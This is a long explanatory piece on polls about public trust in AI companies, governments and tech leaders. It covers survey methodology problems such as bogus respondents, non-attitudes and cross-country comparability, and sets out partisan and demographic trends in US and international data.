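Opt-in surveys usually pay people for each survey they finish, which rewards clicking through as many as possible. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested how common this is in a November 2024 opt-in sample of 11,114 US adults. The survey included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no, and 18% of respondents failed at least one. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had invented, 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, and one in ten said they had visited the International Space Station.

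These respondents tend to say yes rather than answer at random, perhaps because a yes often qualifies people for further paid questions. This is an extreme form of agreement bias, the tendency to agree or answer yes whatever the question. In an earlier Pew study that Mercer cites, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, compared with between 1% and 2% of respondents in probability panels.

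On a trust item, bogus respondents' habit of picking the trusting answer would inflate measured trust, most where real trust is low. If 7% of a sample always picked the trusting answer and 15% of everyone else really trusted AI companies, the poll would show 21%. With real trust at 50%, the same 7% would add only three or four points. Bogus answers are therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's figure being lower than Pew's. If they affected Anthropic's figure at all, they more likely made it too high.

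Pollsters can remove some of these people, but screening can also exclude honest respondents. In Mercer's test, dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7% to 1%. A commercial screening service did nearly as well but flagged almost half the sample. Keeping only respondents who matched voter records raised the share to 12%, because many honest people had declined to give their names and some bogus respondents had supplied details that matched.

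Bogus respondents often claim to be young adults or Hispanic, so they distort opt-in survey results most for these groups. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that errors in opt-in surveys were nearly twice as large for these groups as for the whole population. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts the best-known case, a poll by The Economist and YouGov in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that very few young people denied the Holocaust when Pew put the question to its own panel.

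That poll used the same firm's panel as Anthropic's survey, but some evidence also favours the panel. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters through YouGov in March 2026 and included an invented company, Moros, in a list of real ones. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of it. Opt-in panels evidently differ a good deal in quality, and a good panel's figure for all adults is more credible than its figure for 18- to 29-year-olds.

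### Answers written by AI

Language models make this kind of fraud easier. In Kennedy's hypothetical example, someone who runs five automated accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, earns $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel who used AI in the same way would make about $22 a month, because Pew sends each person fewer than two surveys a month and pays an average of $11 per survey.

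It is hard to know how many survey answers are already AI-generated. Mercer classed 1% of the written answers in the 2024 sample as probably AI-generated, but these were in an easily recognisable style, and models have improved greatly since. According to The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent in 2025 that got past nearly all current detection methods. Trap questions, such as whether the respondent has been to the International Space Station, probably won't help much, since a model can give the answer that fits the person it is imitating.

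Some companies replace respondents altogether, asking a model what the public would think. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reports that Axios presented findings from one such company, Aaru, as a poll of American adults, and later added a note that Aaru runs AI simulations. Kennedy objects that models stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes four attempts to reproduce real survey answers with AI, the first three of which had largely discouraging results. The practice is especially awkward for measuring trust in AI developers, because the estimate would come from a model built by one of those developers.

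### Opinions about organisations people barely know

A real, careful and honest respondent can still have no opinion on a question and make up an answer on the spot because someone asked. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

Trust items about AI developers are especially prone to this. At least 92% of the voters Alvarez and colleagues surveyed had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, but 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of Elon Musk's xAI. Even someone who recognises the name "Anthropic" from a headline may have no idea whether the company keeps its safety promises.

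In 2018 about four in five of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated bodies such as the Partnership on AI instead of answering "don't know". Few of them can have known much about the Partnership, which was less than two years old, yet they expressed more confidence in it than in the federal government. They were presumably reacting to its pleasant name or to the short description on the screen, and their ratings might have changed once it did something newsworthy.

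Poll results can depend heavily on whether people are allowed to say they don't know. In April 2026, Verasight asked 2,000 adults for their opinions of technology executives and offered "not familiar with this person" as an answer (*Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026). For Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 50% chose that answer, 24% were neither favourable nor unfavourable, 13% were unfavourable and 12% were favourable.

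In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked about 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". TechSpot reports that 24% trusted Amodei. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the "don't trust" figures for several other executives, and for each of them the "trust" and "don't trust" shares add up to 100%. The poll therefore seems to have had no "don't know" option, in which case 76% chose "don't trust" for Amodei.

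The polls asked different questions of different age groups, so one can't simply subtract one result from the other. Still, it is hard to believe that three quarters of young adults had considered Amodei's record and judged it poor. Someone who has never heard of him could sensibly answer "don't trust" to mean only that they aren't willing to rely on him, without believing that he would let them down. But obscurity can't fully explain low trust, since Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are well known and scored only 30% and 29%.

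One remedy is to ask first whether people know the company. In the Harris Poll's annual reputation ranking, respondents rate only companies they are at least somewhat familiar with. Anthropic came 15th of 100 in 2026. The filter removes many non-attitudes but also changes whose opinion the poll measures. Alvarez and colleagues found that awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high school education. Anthropic's score therefore gives extra weight to the opinions of Democrats and highly educated people. Each company's score also rests on only about 325 ratings. For an ordinary percentage, a sample of that size would have a margin of error of more than five points.

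### Comparing countries

In 2025, 65% of people in India and 32% in Japan told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI. This is a 33-point difference in trust only if the question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in both countries, a condition called measurement invariance.

Statisticians often express the idea with a simple equation for each country:

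answer = a + b × trust + error.

Here b is how strongly people's answers respond to their actual trust, and a is the level those answers start from. If b is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how trust relates to other things, such as age. To compare average trust, they also need a to be the same. Otherwise an Indian and a Japanese respondent with identical attitudes would give different answers. Researchers can check whether a and b are the same by asking several questions about the same attitude and seeing whether the answers fit together in the same way in both countries. They can't do this with a single question, like this one from Ipsos.

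The way people answer surveys may differ between countries. Agreement bias is often stronger in some countries than in others, and Ipsos probably asked people whether they agreed with a statement. On a separate question about AI companions, very few people in Japan chose the most enthusiastic answer and 18% chose "don't know", nearly double the global average. Reluctance to commit to an answer would lower any score that counts only people who agree.

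A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose trust follows a bell curve in both countries, and people agree with the statement once their trust passes some threshold. If the Japanese threshold were higher by a modest 0.3 standard deviations, then 43% of Japanese respondents would agree under the Indian threshold, instead of 32%, and a third of the gap would disappear. Removing the whole gap would take a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which seems too large to explain by answering style alone. Some of the gap is therefore probably real, and some of that may be because Indians and Japanese were judging different governments.

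Good translation makes survey answers only partly comparable across countries. Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate their questionnaire and then translate it back to catch changes in meaning. This helps ensure that "moderate confidence" is the right phrase in each language, but people in different countries may still need different amounts of confidence before they choose it. It is safer to compare rankings within each country, such as whether people trust universities more than companies. If people in one country tend to agree with everything, that would raise both scores but leave their order much the same.

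In poorer countries, the people who can answer online surveys are often unrepresentative of the population. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents to the survey by Gillespie and colleagues were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The researchers also report slightly too few people over 65 in eight countries. Differences between countries persisted when they controlled for age and education, but no adjustment can show what Nigerians without internet access think. The skew may well inflate measured trust. In Anthropic's US survey, people who used AI daily both at work and at home were more trusting of every institution on the list, and they too tended to be young, urban and educated.

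### Who pays for the survey

A sponsor can usually influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing the topics, the wording and which results to put in the headline.

Anthropic published a finding that AI companies were the least trusted of all the institutions it asked about. A finding against the sponsor's interest is usually more credible, but it is not so clear that this one goes against Anthropic's. The question was about AI companies in general, and Anthropic presents itself as a company that wants more oversight. Its announcement lists its own policy proposals as relevant to the findings, including mandatory independent safety testing, and low trust in the industry can support the case for them.

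KPMG, an accountancy and consulting firm, helped fund the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, who state that the university team did the research independently. There is no sign that KPMG altered any results, but its interests overlap with the choice of subject, because the survey asked employees whether their organisations had a coherent AI strategy, AI training and AI governance, all of which consultants sell.

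Political groups often commission polls to find out which messages work. Navigator Research, which published *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), also publishes guidance on messaging. This doesn't prove bias, and anyone can check the questions because Navigator publishes its toplines. What respondents read before a question also matters. In *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026), the strategy firm Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted the company. Only after this did the firm ask what they thought about AI in war. It reported "genuine praise" for Anthropic across party lines, but this is weak evidence of what people thought of the company before they read the description.

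Researchers can publish an analysis plan in advance to limit their freedom to pick convenient results. Zhang and Dafoe, whose funding came from philanthropic organisations, did so for nearly all of their analysis and labelled the unplanned part as exploratory. Few of the widely reported polls on trust in AI come with such a plan.

### A checklist for reading a trust poll

- Did anyone interview real people? FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* gives this poll aggregator's rule: without interviews, it isn't a poll.
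- Which people? The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) has a headline that leaves out the fact that everyone in the CNBC poll was between 18 and 34.
- Could respondents sign themselves up? If so, be wary of results for young adults or for rare opinions, and ignore any suggestion that a huge sample guarantees accuracy.
- What were the exact question and answers, and which answers did the pollster add together to get the headline figure?
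- Could people say that they didn't know, and how many had heard of the company at all?
- If the poll compares countries, does the ranking of institutions within each country support the same conclusion as the raw percentages?
- Who paid, and did they publish every question or only the interesting ones?
- Does a survey with a different sponsor and a different method point the same way?

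## Whom the public trusts with AI

Wording, sampling and answering habits all shift the percentages, so the safest comparisons are between institutions in the same survey. In US surveys, experts, universities and hospitals rank at or near the top for trust. Whether AI companies rank above or below the government varies between surveys, probably largely because the questions name different tasks.

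### Companies and governments in the United States

Anthropic asked Americans in late 2025 whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used, and AI companies came last. On 6 May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and AI companies did better than several other institutions, including the federal government. Morning Consult reports net scores, which are the share who say an institution can be trusted minus the share who say it can't.

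| Institution | Anthropic: trusted to make decisions about AI | Morning Consult: net trust to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% | – |
| International bodies | 20% | – |
| Federal government | 20% | −28 |
| State and local government | 19% | −22 |
| AI companies | 15% | −14 |
| News organisations | – | −22 |
| Large tech companies | – | −18 |
| Banks and financial institutions | – | −7 |
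| Schools and universities | – | −3 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | – | −1 |

No institution on Morning Consult's list had a positive net score. Only respondents' friends (+5), their families (+7) and respondents themselves (+16) did. Small differences in the table mean little, because a net score from a sample this size has a margin of error of about five points, compared with about three for an ordinary percentage. The 14-point gap between AI companies and the federal government is probably not due to chance.

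The obvious explanation for the reversal is the task, since trusting someone to make decisions about AI for everyone else depends partly on legitimacy. Someone might think a developer handles its own technology better than a federal department would and still want the government to have the final say.

However, the two pollsters also scored trust differently, and that alone could reverse the order. Suppose 30% of people trust the federal government and 58% don't, while 26% trust AI companies and 40% don't. The government is four points ahead if only the share who trust each institution is counted, as Anthropic did, but 14 points behind on a net score, which subtracts the share who don't. Such a reversal could easily happen if fewer people have an opinion of AI companies than of the government.

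Other surveys suggest that counting isn't the whole explanation. Pew's February 2026 survey put companies ahead of the government on a simple share, 33% to 25%, although Pew asked about the government as a regulator. Gillespie and colleagues asked about developing and using AI. At least half of their American respondents had low confidence in the government, while most had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies. Anthropic's survey is the exception, and the only one of the four with a question about making decisions.

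A 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe doesn't fit this pattern. Its respondents had much more confidence in tech companies than in the federal government, even to manage AI. Opinion may have changed since then, or "manage" may have sounded more like running a project than making rules for other people. The task respondents are asked about is still the best available explanation for whom they trust, but confirming it would take a split-sample experiment.

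The 43% for independent experts also needs some caution, because "independent" is a favorable description and respondents could imagine whichever experts they liked. A real panel would have named members, a source of funding and critics, and might well score lower.

### Confidence in institutions around the world

In late 2024 and early 2025, Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people in 47 countries about their confidence in five kinds of institution to develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

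| Institution | Advanced economies: low / moderate / high | Emerging economies: low / moderate / high |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 15% / 35% / 50% | 12% / 30% / 58% |
| Healthcare institutions | 22% / 37% / 41% | 20% / 33% / 47% |
| Big technology companies | 36% / 34% / 30% | 16% / 29% / 55% |
| Commercial organisations | 40% / 37% / 23% | 25% / 36% / 39% |
| National government | 42% / 32% / 26% | 35% / 26% / 39% |

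Universities are the most trusted with AI in both emerging and advanced economies, and governments have the largest share of people reporting low confidence in them. Trust in big technology companies differs most between the two groups. In emerging economies these companies are almost level with universities and ahead of hospitals, while in advanced economies they are well behind both.

High confidence in big technology companies is 25 points more common in emerging economies than elsewhere, while the gap is only eight points for universities and six for healthcare. People in different countries may use the same scale differently, but a general habit of choosing favourable answers should raise confidence in every institution by a similar amount, so it can't account for most of the gap for technology companies. The online samples in poorer countries are urban and educated, which might account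 for it if such people are unusually keen on technology.

More than 90% of people in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 46% in New Zealand. People in different countries may have been judging different companies, since a respondent in China could reasonably think first of Huawei or Tencent.

Views of governments vary widely within both groups. In Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China, between 65% and 90% of people had at least moderate confidence in their government. In 13 other countries, including Argentina, Colombia, Italy, Japan and the United States, between 50% and 67% had low confidence. Some of the highest figures are probably less reliable than Norway's, because people in those countries may hesitate to criticise the government to a stranger.

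### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Surveys should ask separately about trust in government as a regulator of AI, because a government that uses AI badly might still regulate it well, or the reverse. In spring 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54%, according to Stanford HAI. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), and lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%), Hungary (33%) and Great Britain (39%).

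Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries, about how much people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively rather than responsibly. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the US between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Answers of "a lot" or "some" counted as trusting, and "not too much" or "none" as not trusting. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 55% who trusted their own country. The median is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked, so Greece counts as much as India. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site.

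The two surveys rank individual countries differently. Indonesia is 11 points ahead of India in the Ipsos survey (76% to 65%) but 15 points behind it in Pew's (74% to 89%). Indonesia's figure is almost the same in both surveys, so nearly all of the reversal comes from India's.

The surveys agree more about where trust is low. The United States, Japan and Hungary have the three lowest figures in the Ipsos survey, and Gillespie and colleagues found that at least half of people in each of these countries had low confidence in the government's own use of AI. They found the same in Greece, which came last in Pew's survey. People in these countries may distrust their governments in general, but a new AI regulator there would probably still start with little public trust.

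Pew also asked about three powers whose rules affect people far beyond their borders. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives these medians:

| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU's lead doesn't depend on its own citizens. A median of 54% trusted the EU to regulate AI in the nine member countries Pew surveyed, and a median of 48% did elsewhere, still well above the overall figure for the US. According to Stanford HAI, 43% of Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI and 44% trusted their own country to do so. Within the EU, Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting of it, and Greeks and Italians were among the least.

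Few of Pew's respondents are likely to have compared European, American and Chinese AI rules. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 83% of people were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. People who don't know their own country's rules are unlikely to know foreign ones, so Pew's medians probably reflect general impressions of the EU, the US and China more than opinions about their regulation of AI.

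### Named companies and products

Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) puts the negative share at about three in five. American results are similar. Morning Consult calculates the percentage of people familiar with each brand who distrust it, then averages the results within each of 198 categories. AI ranks tenth worst, with average distrust of 25.5%, compared with 32.2% for tobacco.

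Some individual brands are trusted much more than the AI industry as a whole. Morning Consult also asks Americans whether they trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing". In the table, "trust" combines "a lot" and "some", and "distrust" combines "not much" and "not at all". The last column leaves out people with no opinion.

| Brand, March–April 2026 | Trust | Distrust | Don't know or no opinion | Trust among those with an opinion |
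|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |

Anthropic and Meta AI both have a net score of +8. Most Americans have an opinion of Meta AI, and they are divided. Nearly three quarters have no opinion of Anthropic, so one widely reported scandal or success could change its score a great deal. The 65% in the last column is not an estimate of how many Americans would trust Anthropic if they all learned about it, because the people who already know the company are disproportionately Democrats and graduates, and their trust might not be typical either.

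Five of the six brands have positive net scores, even though the same pollster found −14 for "AI companies". In 2018, by contrast, Zhang and Dafoe found less confidence in famous firms than in tech companies as a category. One difference is that several of Morning Consult's brands are products. Someone who rates Gemini may be thinking about whether it gives good answers, which has little to do with how Google tests a dangerous model. "Do the right thing" is probably also an easier standard to meet than using AI responsibly.

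British consumers also seem able to like an AI product while viewing the industry unfavourably. YouGov's impression score, which measures general positive or negative feeling, was 10.7 for ChatGPT among those who had heard of it, compared with an average of −3.6 for AI brands. These scores measure how much people like a brand, not whether they trust it.

Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT in more countries than any other AI brand. ChatGPT's net trust ranges from 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India to 7 in Australia and 3 in Canada, with 18 in the United States and 11 in the United Kingdom. Morning Consult's figures don't support its conclusion that distrust is almost entirely an English-speaking phenomenon. The Netherlands (10) and Sweden (11) score below the United States, and Germany, Italy, Japan and France are only two to four points above it. Trust in ChatGPT is low in most of the rich countries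 on the list, and confidence in big technology companies is also lower in advanced economies.

Morning Consult gave respondents a list of statements about US AI companies. While 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and have impressive technology, only 13% agreed that they sincerely want to limit the harm their products might do, and 13% that they are upfront about risks. A larger share, 31%, agreed that the companies put profit before the public good. More people therefore credit the companies with skill than with good motives or honesty. All the shares are low, though, and many respondents may have skipped statements they half agreed with.

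### The people in charge

12% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement.

CNBC and Generation Lab asked about nine leaders by name in their August 2026 survey of Americans aged 18 to 34. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, with 35% trusting him to act responsibly on AI, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*. Sam Altman of OpenAI had 31%, Elon Musk 30%, Mark Zuckerberg 29%, Sundar Pichai of Google 26% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 24%. Trust was lowest in Peter Thiel (21%) and Alex Karp (19%), the chairman and chief executive of Palantir, a data analysis company that works with the military and immigration authorities.

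With about 1,000 respondents, the order of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg could easily be due to chance. The larger differences are harder to interpret because the poll seems to have had no "don't know" option. Pichai and Amodei both scored below Altman, although Gemini and Anthropic do better than OpenAI in Morning Consult's data among people with an opinion. The more likely reason is that fewer respondents knew who Pichai and Amodei were, but young adults may instead admire the companies more than the men who run them. Low recognition, Palantir's reputation, or both may also have hurt the scores of Palantir's leaders.

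Some pollsters ask about AI leaders only as a group. On 13 November, for example, YouGov asked Americans *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). Respondents don't need to recognize individual names, but their answers can't show whether they trust Nadella more than Karp.

Amodei has called the industry's problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that comes from decades of scepticism towards big institutions, The News International reports. He has an interest in this explanation, since it puts much of the blame elsewhere, but it is partly right. Morning Consult's respondents distrusted the federal government and news organisations with AI even more than they distrusted AI companies. General scepticism can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same respondents were less distrustful of banks and retailers, and the Bentley-Gallup survey found that Americans trust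 businesses less to use AI responsibly than to serve society in general.

### Income, age, party and use of AI

Among the groups of Americans Morning Consult compares, the widest reported gap in trust in AI companies is by income. People earning $100,000 or more gave the companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. If each group had about 300 people, the margin of error on the 33-point gap would be about 14 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Higher earners may expect to gain more from AI, or may have had better experiences with institutions in general.

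Age has a less obvious effect, with the youngest adults trusting AI brands least and the next generation trusting them most. Average net trust across ten leading AI brands was 4 among Americans in Generation Z, 18 among millennials, 14 in Generation X and 9 among baby boomers. Morning Consult adds that Generation Z reports less trust in consumer brands generally, so not all of this gap is specific to AI. Because the youngest adults are less trusting, the CNBC poll, whose respondents were mostly under 30, may make AI leaders look less trusted than they are among all adults.

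Young adults are less trusting in some countries than in others. Across 28 countries, net trust in ChatGPT averages 38 among people aged 18 to 29, 40 among those aged 30 to 44, and 27 among those over 65. In the United States, net trust is 13 among the youngest group and 26 among the next. Britain, Canada and Australia have a similar dip among the youngest adults, though people over 65 are the least trusting in all four countries.

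The gap between men and women also seems to depend on the country. American men gave ChatGPT a net score nine points higher than American women did, but men's and women's average scores across the 28 countries were almost identical.

Republicans trust AI brands more than Democrats do, by a net score of 19 to 11, and independents trust them least, at 6. The eight-point gap between the parties would close if four in every hundred Democrats moved from distrust to trust, because each move changes the net score by two points. Some companies divide the parties more. In the Harris Poll's 2026 reputation ranking, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Axios. Axios adds that AI companies with smaller party gaps generally had better reputations overall. This is partly because one party's dislike lowers a company's average score.

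People who use AI more tend to have more confidence in organisations to develop and use it. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between the two. Squaring that figure shows that they share 16% of their variation, so many heavy users have little confidence and many non-users have a lot.

Using AI may build trust in developers, but trusting people may also be quicker to try it. Anthropic's results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. The 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted every institution more, not only AI companies. A good experience with a chatbot is not an obvious reason to trust an international body, so these people were probably already more trusting, or belonged to groups that are. Nearly two thirds of them called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. The link between use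 and trust could therefore weaken as AI spreads to more cautious people.

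## How stable trust has been

In August 2024, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues found the same share eighteen months later. An unchanged total shows only that any shifts in opinion roughly cancelled out. Republicans' and Democrats' views diverged over this period, even though the total stayed the same. Many individuals can also change their answers without altering any group's total, so finding out how many did requires interviewing the same people more than once.

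### Republicans and Democrats change places

Pew asked about companies and the government in both surveys. The table shows the share who answered "not too much" or "none". Each party includes people who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies: all adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| US companies: Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
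| US companies: Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| US government: all adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| US government: Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| US government: Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |

The total for companies didn't move because the parties are nearly equal in size. In the topline from Pew Research Center (2026), Republicans make up 46% of the sample and Democrats 49%, so the two shifts almost cancel:

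(0.46 × −7) + (0.49 × 6) ≈ −0.3 points.

The same sum for the government gives a rise of 5.7 points, close to the five that Pew reports. All of that rise was in the share with no confidence at all in the government, which went from 21% to 26%. The share answering "not too much" stayed at 41%.

Some of these shifts could come from people changing parties rather than opinions. If Democrats who had confidence in the government became Republicans after the 2024 election, distrust would rise among the remaining Democrats even if nobody's opinion changed. But this can't explain much of the 20-point rise, because producing all of it would require about 27% of Democrats to have left the party, all of them people who didn't distrust the government.

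### Confidence in the government and the party in power

Between Pew's 2024 survey, when Joe Biden was president, and its 2026 survey, when Donald Trump was, Republicans became more confident that the government could regulate AI effectively, and Democrats became much less confident. Distrust of the government on AI regulation was 16 points more common among Republicans in 2024 and 13 points more common among Democrats in 2026, a shift of 29 points. The partisan gap in distrust of companies, which had not changed hands, shifted by 13 points.

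Many people probably take "the U.S. government" to mean the current administration. The timing of the shift is consistent with this. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in Pew's spring 2025 global survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI well. That survey asked a different question, but the order of the parties had already reversed within a few months of Trump's inauguration, before most people could have seen any results from new AI policies.

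Democrats might instead have been judging the policies themselves. The new administration favoured deregulation and reversed earlier oversight measures, which would worry people who wanted strict rules. This explanation works less well for Republicans. In 2024, 55% of them were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much (Pew Research Center, 2025). They had some reason to lose confidence when the government reduced oversight, yet as a group they became more confident. Some may have come to think that effective regulation meant light regulation, but loyalty to a president seems a simpler explanation for most of the change.

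Gallup (2025), however, found that 36% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trusted the federal government to act in society's best interest in May 2025, so Trump's return had not produced a wide partisan gap on that broader question. People may think of the whole federal workforce when asked about society's interests and of the president when asked about AI policy. Two Pew surveys under two presidents are too few to settle the question, and the next change of party in the White House will allow a better test.

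The smaller shift on companies may be part of a wider change in how the parties see AI. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, but the parties were level in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2026, more Democrats than Republicans held this view, at 56% to 49%, in the Pew figures that Roser cites. The gap was already there under Biden, and the parties' views kept shifting well after Trump took office, so the change looks more gradual than a simple response to an election.

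### Whether a change is larger than chance

The margin of error for a change between two polls is larger than for either poll alone, since chance affects both. With sample sizes n₁ and n₂, shares p₁ and p₂, and a design effect d for the precision lost through weighting, the standard error of the difference is

√(d × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]).

Pew interviewed 5,410 people in 2024 and 5,119 in 2026, with a design effect of about 1.4 each time. For the rise from 62% to 67% in distrust of the government, this gives

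√(1.4 × [0.62 × 0.38/5,410 + 0.67 × 0.33/5,119]) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.2 points either way. The five-point rise is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. The margin for companies is almost the same, which means that "no change" there is compatible with a real rise or fall of about two points.

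The party shifts also pass this test. If each survey included about 2,400 people from each party, the margin of error for a change within one party would be a little over three points, and the smallest shift in the table was six points.

The formula assumes the two samples are separate. Pew draws them from the same panel, so some people may have answered both times. Those people's two answers are probably similar, which would make the true error smaller than the formula's estimate.

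The share of Americans who told Gallup they trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% of 3,007 people in 2025 to 27% of 3,270 in 2026. Assuming the same design effect as Pew's, 1.4, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 points and the margin of error is 2.7, so the four-point fall is probably real. This conclusion is less certain than Pew's because both percentages are rounded. If the unrounded fall was only three points, a design effect of 1.8 would put it within the margin of error.

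### Gallup's figures for businesses

Gallup's question about businesses has run for longer than Pew's about companies. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report* found that in 2023, 79% of Americans didn't trust companies to use AI responsibly, leaving 21% who did. Trust then rose for two years to 31% in 2025, before falling to 27%. The ten-point rise is more than eight times its standard error, again assuming a design effect of 1.4. Trust in businesses thus grew by about half over a period not much longer than the one in which Pew's total didn't change.

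PR Newswire's *Public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low* (2024) reports that Stephanie Marken of Gallup linked that year's easing of worries about AI to growing familiarity. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI continued to grow, from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. But between 2025 and 2026, the share who think AI does more harm than good went back up from 31% to 39%, and trust in businesses fell. If growing familiarity had reassured people earlier, something else now outweighed its effect.

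Part of the fall may have little to do with AI. Trust in businesses to act in society's best interest also slipped over that year, from 43% to 41% (Bentley University and Gallup). The share of people who distrust the federal government to do so rose from 69% to 74%, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026).

The largest reported fall was among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, while the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Each survey included around 400 people in this age group, so a ten-point change would have a margin of error of about seven points. The fall is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the largest of several changes is usually partly due to chance. This age group's general attitudes toward AI also worsened. *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in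 June 2026, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30 (55%) were more concerned than excited about AI.

Gallup's results for Republicans seem to contradict Pew's. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses fell from 41% to 35% between May 2025 and May 2026, whereas Pew found less distrust of companies among Republicans in February 2026 than in August 2024. Both could be right if Republicans' trust rose after the election and had begun to fall by the following year, since Pew's two surveys were eighteen months apart and couldn't show a peak between them. The different wording could also explain the discrepancy, because a Republican might admire the companies that build AI but dislike how an insurer or an employer uses it.

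### Company reputations by party

The Harris Poll's reputation ranking shows a similar partisan split for named developers. In 2024 OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, The Washington Times reports, and scores for Meta, Nvidia, X and TikTok had also risen among Republicans relative to Democrats. Each company receives so few ratings that any one gap is imprecise, but movement in the same direction across several companies is better evidence of a partisan shift.

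Anthropic had a gap of only one point in 2026. Harris's chief executive, John Gerzema, described it as the exception to the other firms' shift to the right, but the ranking hadn't included Anthropic before, so it doesn't show whether the company's gap had changed. One plausible reason for the small gap is that the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. If people judge AI companies partly by how well they get on with the president, a company that quarrels with the White House could lose Republican support and gain some from Democrats. A single company is weak evidence for this, especially since a reputation score also reflects things other than trust.

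### The alarm of autumn 2026

In September 2026, several AI leaders called for development to slow down, amid warnings about rogue AI agents and other dangers of the technology. Pollsters soon asked about it, but few had asked the same question before.

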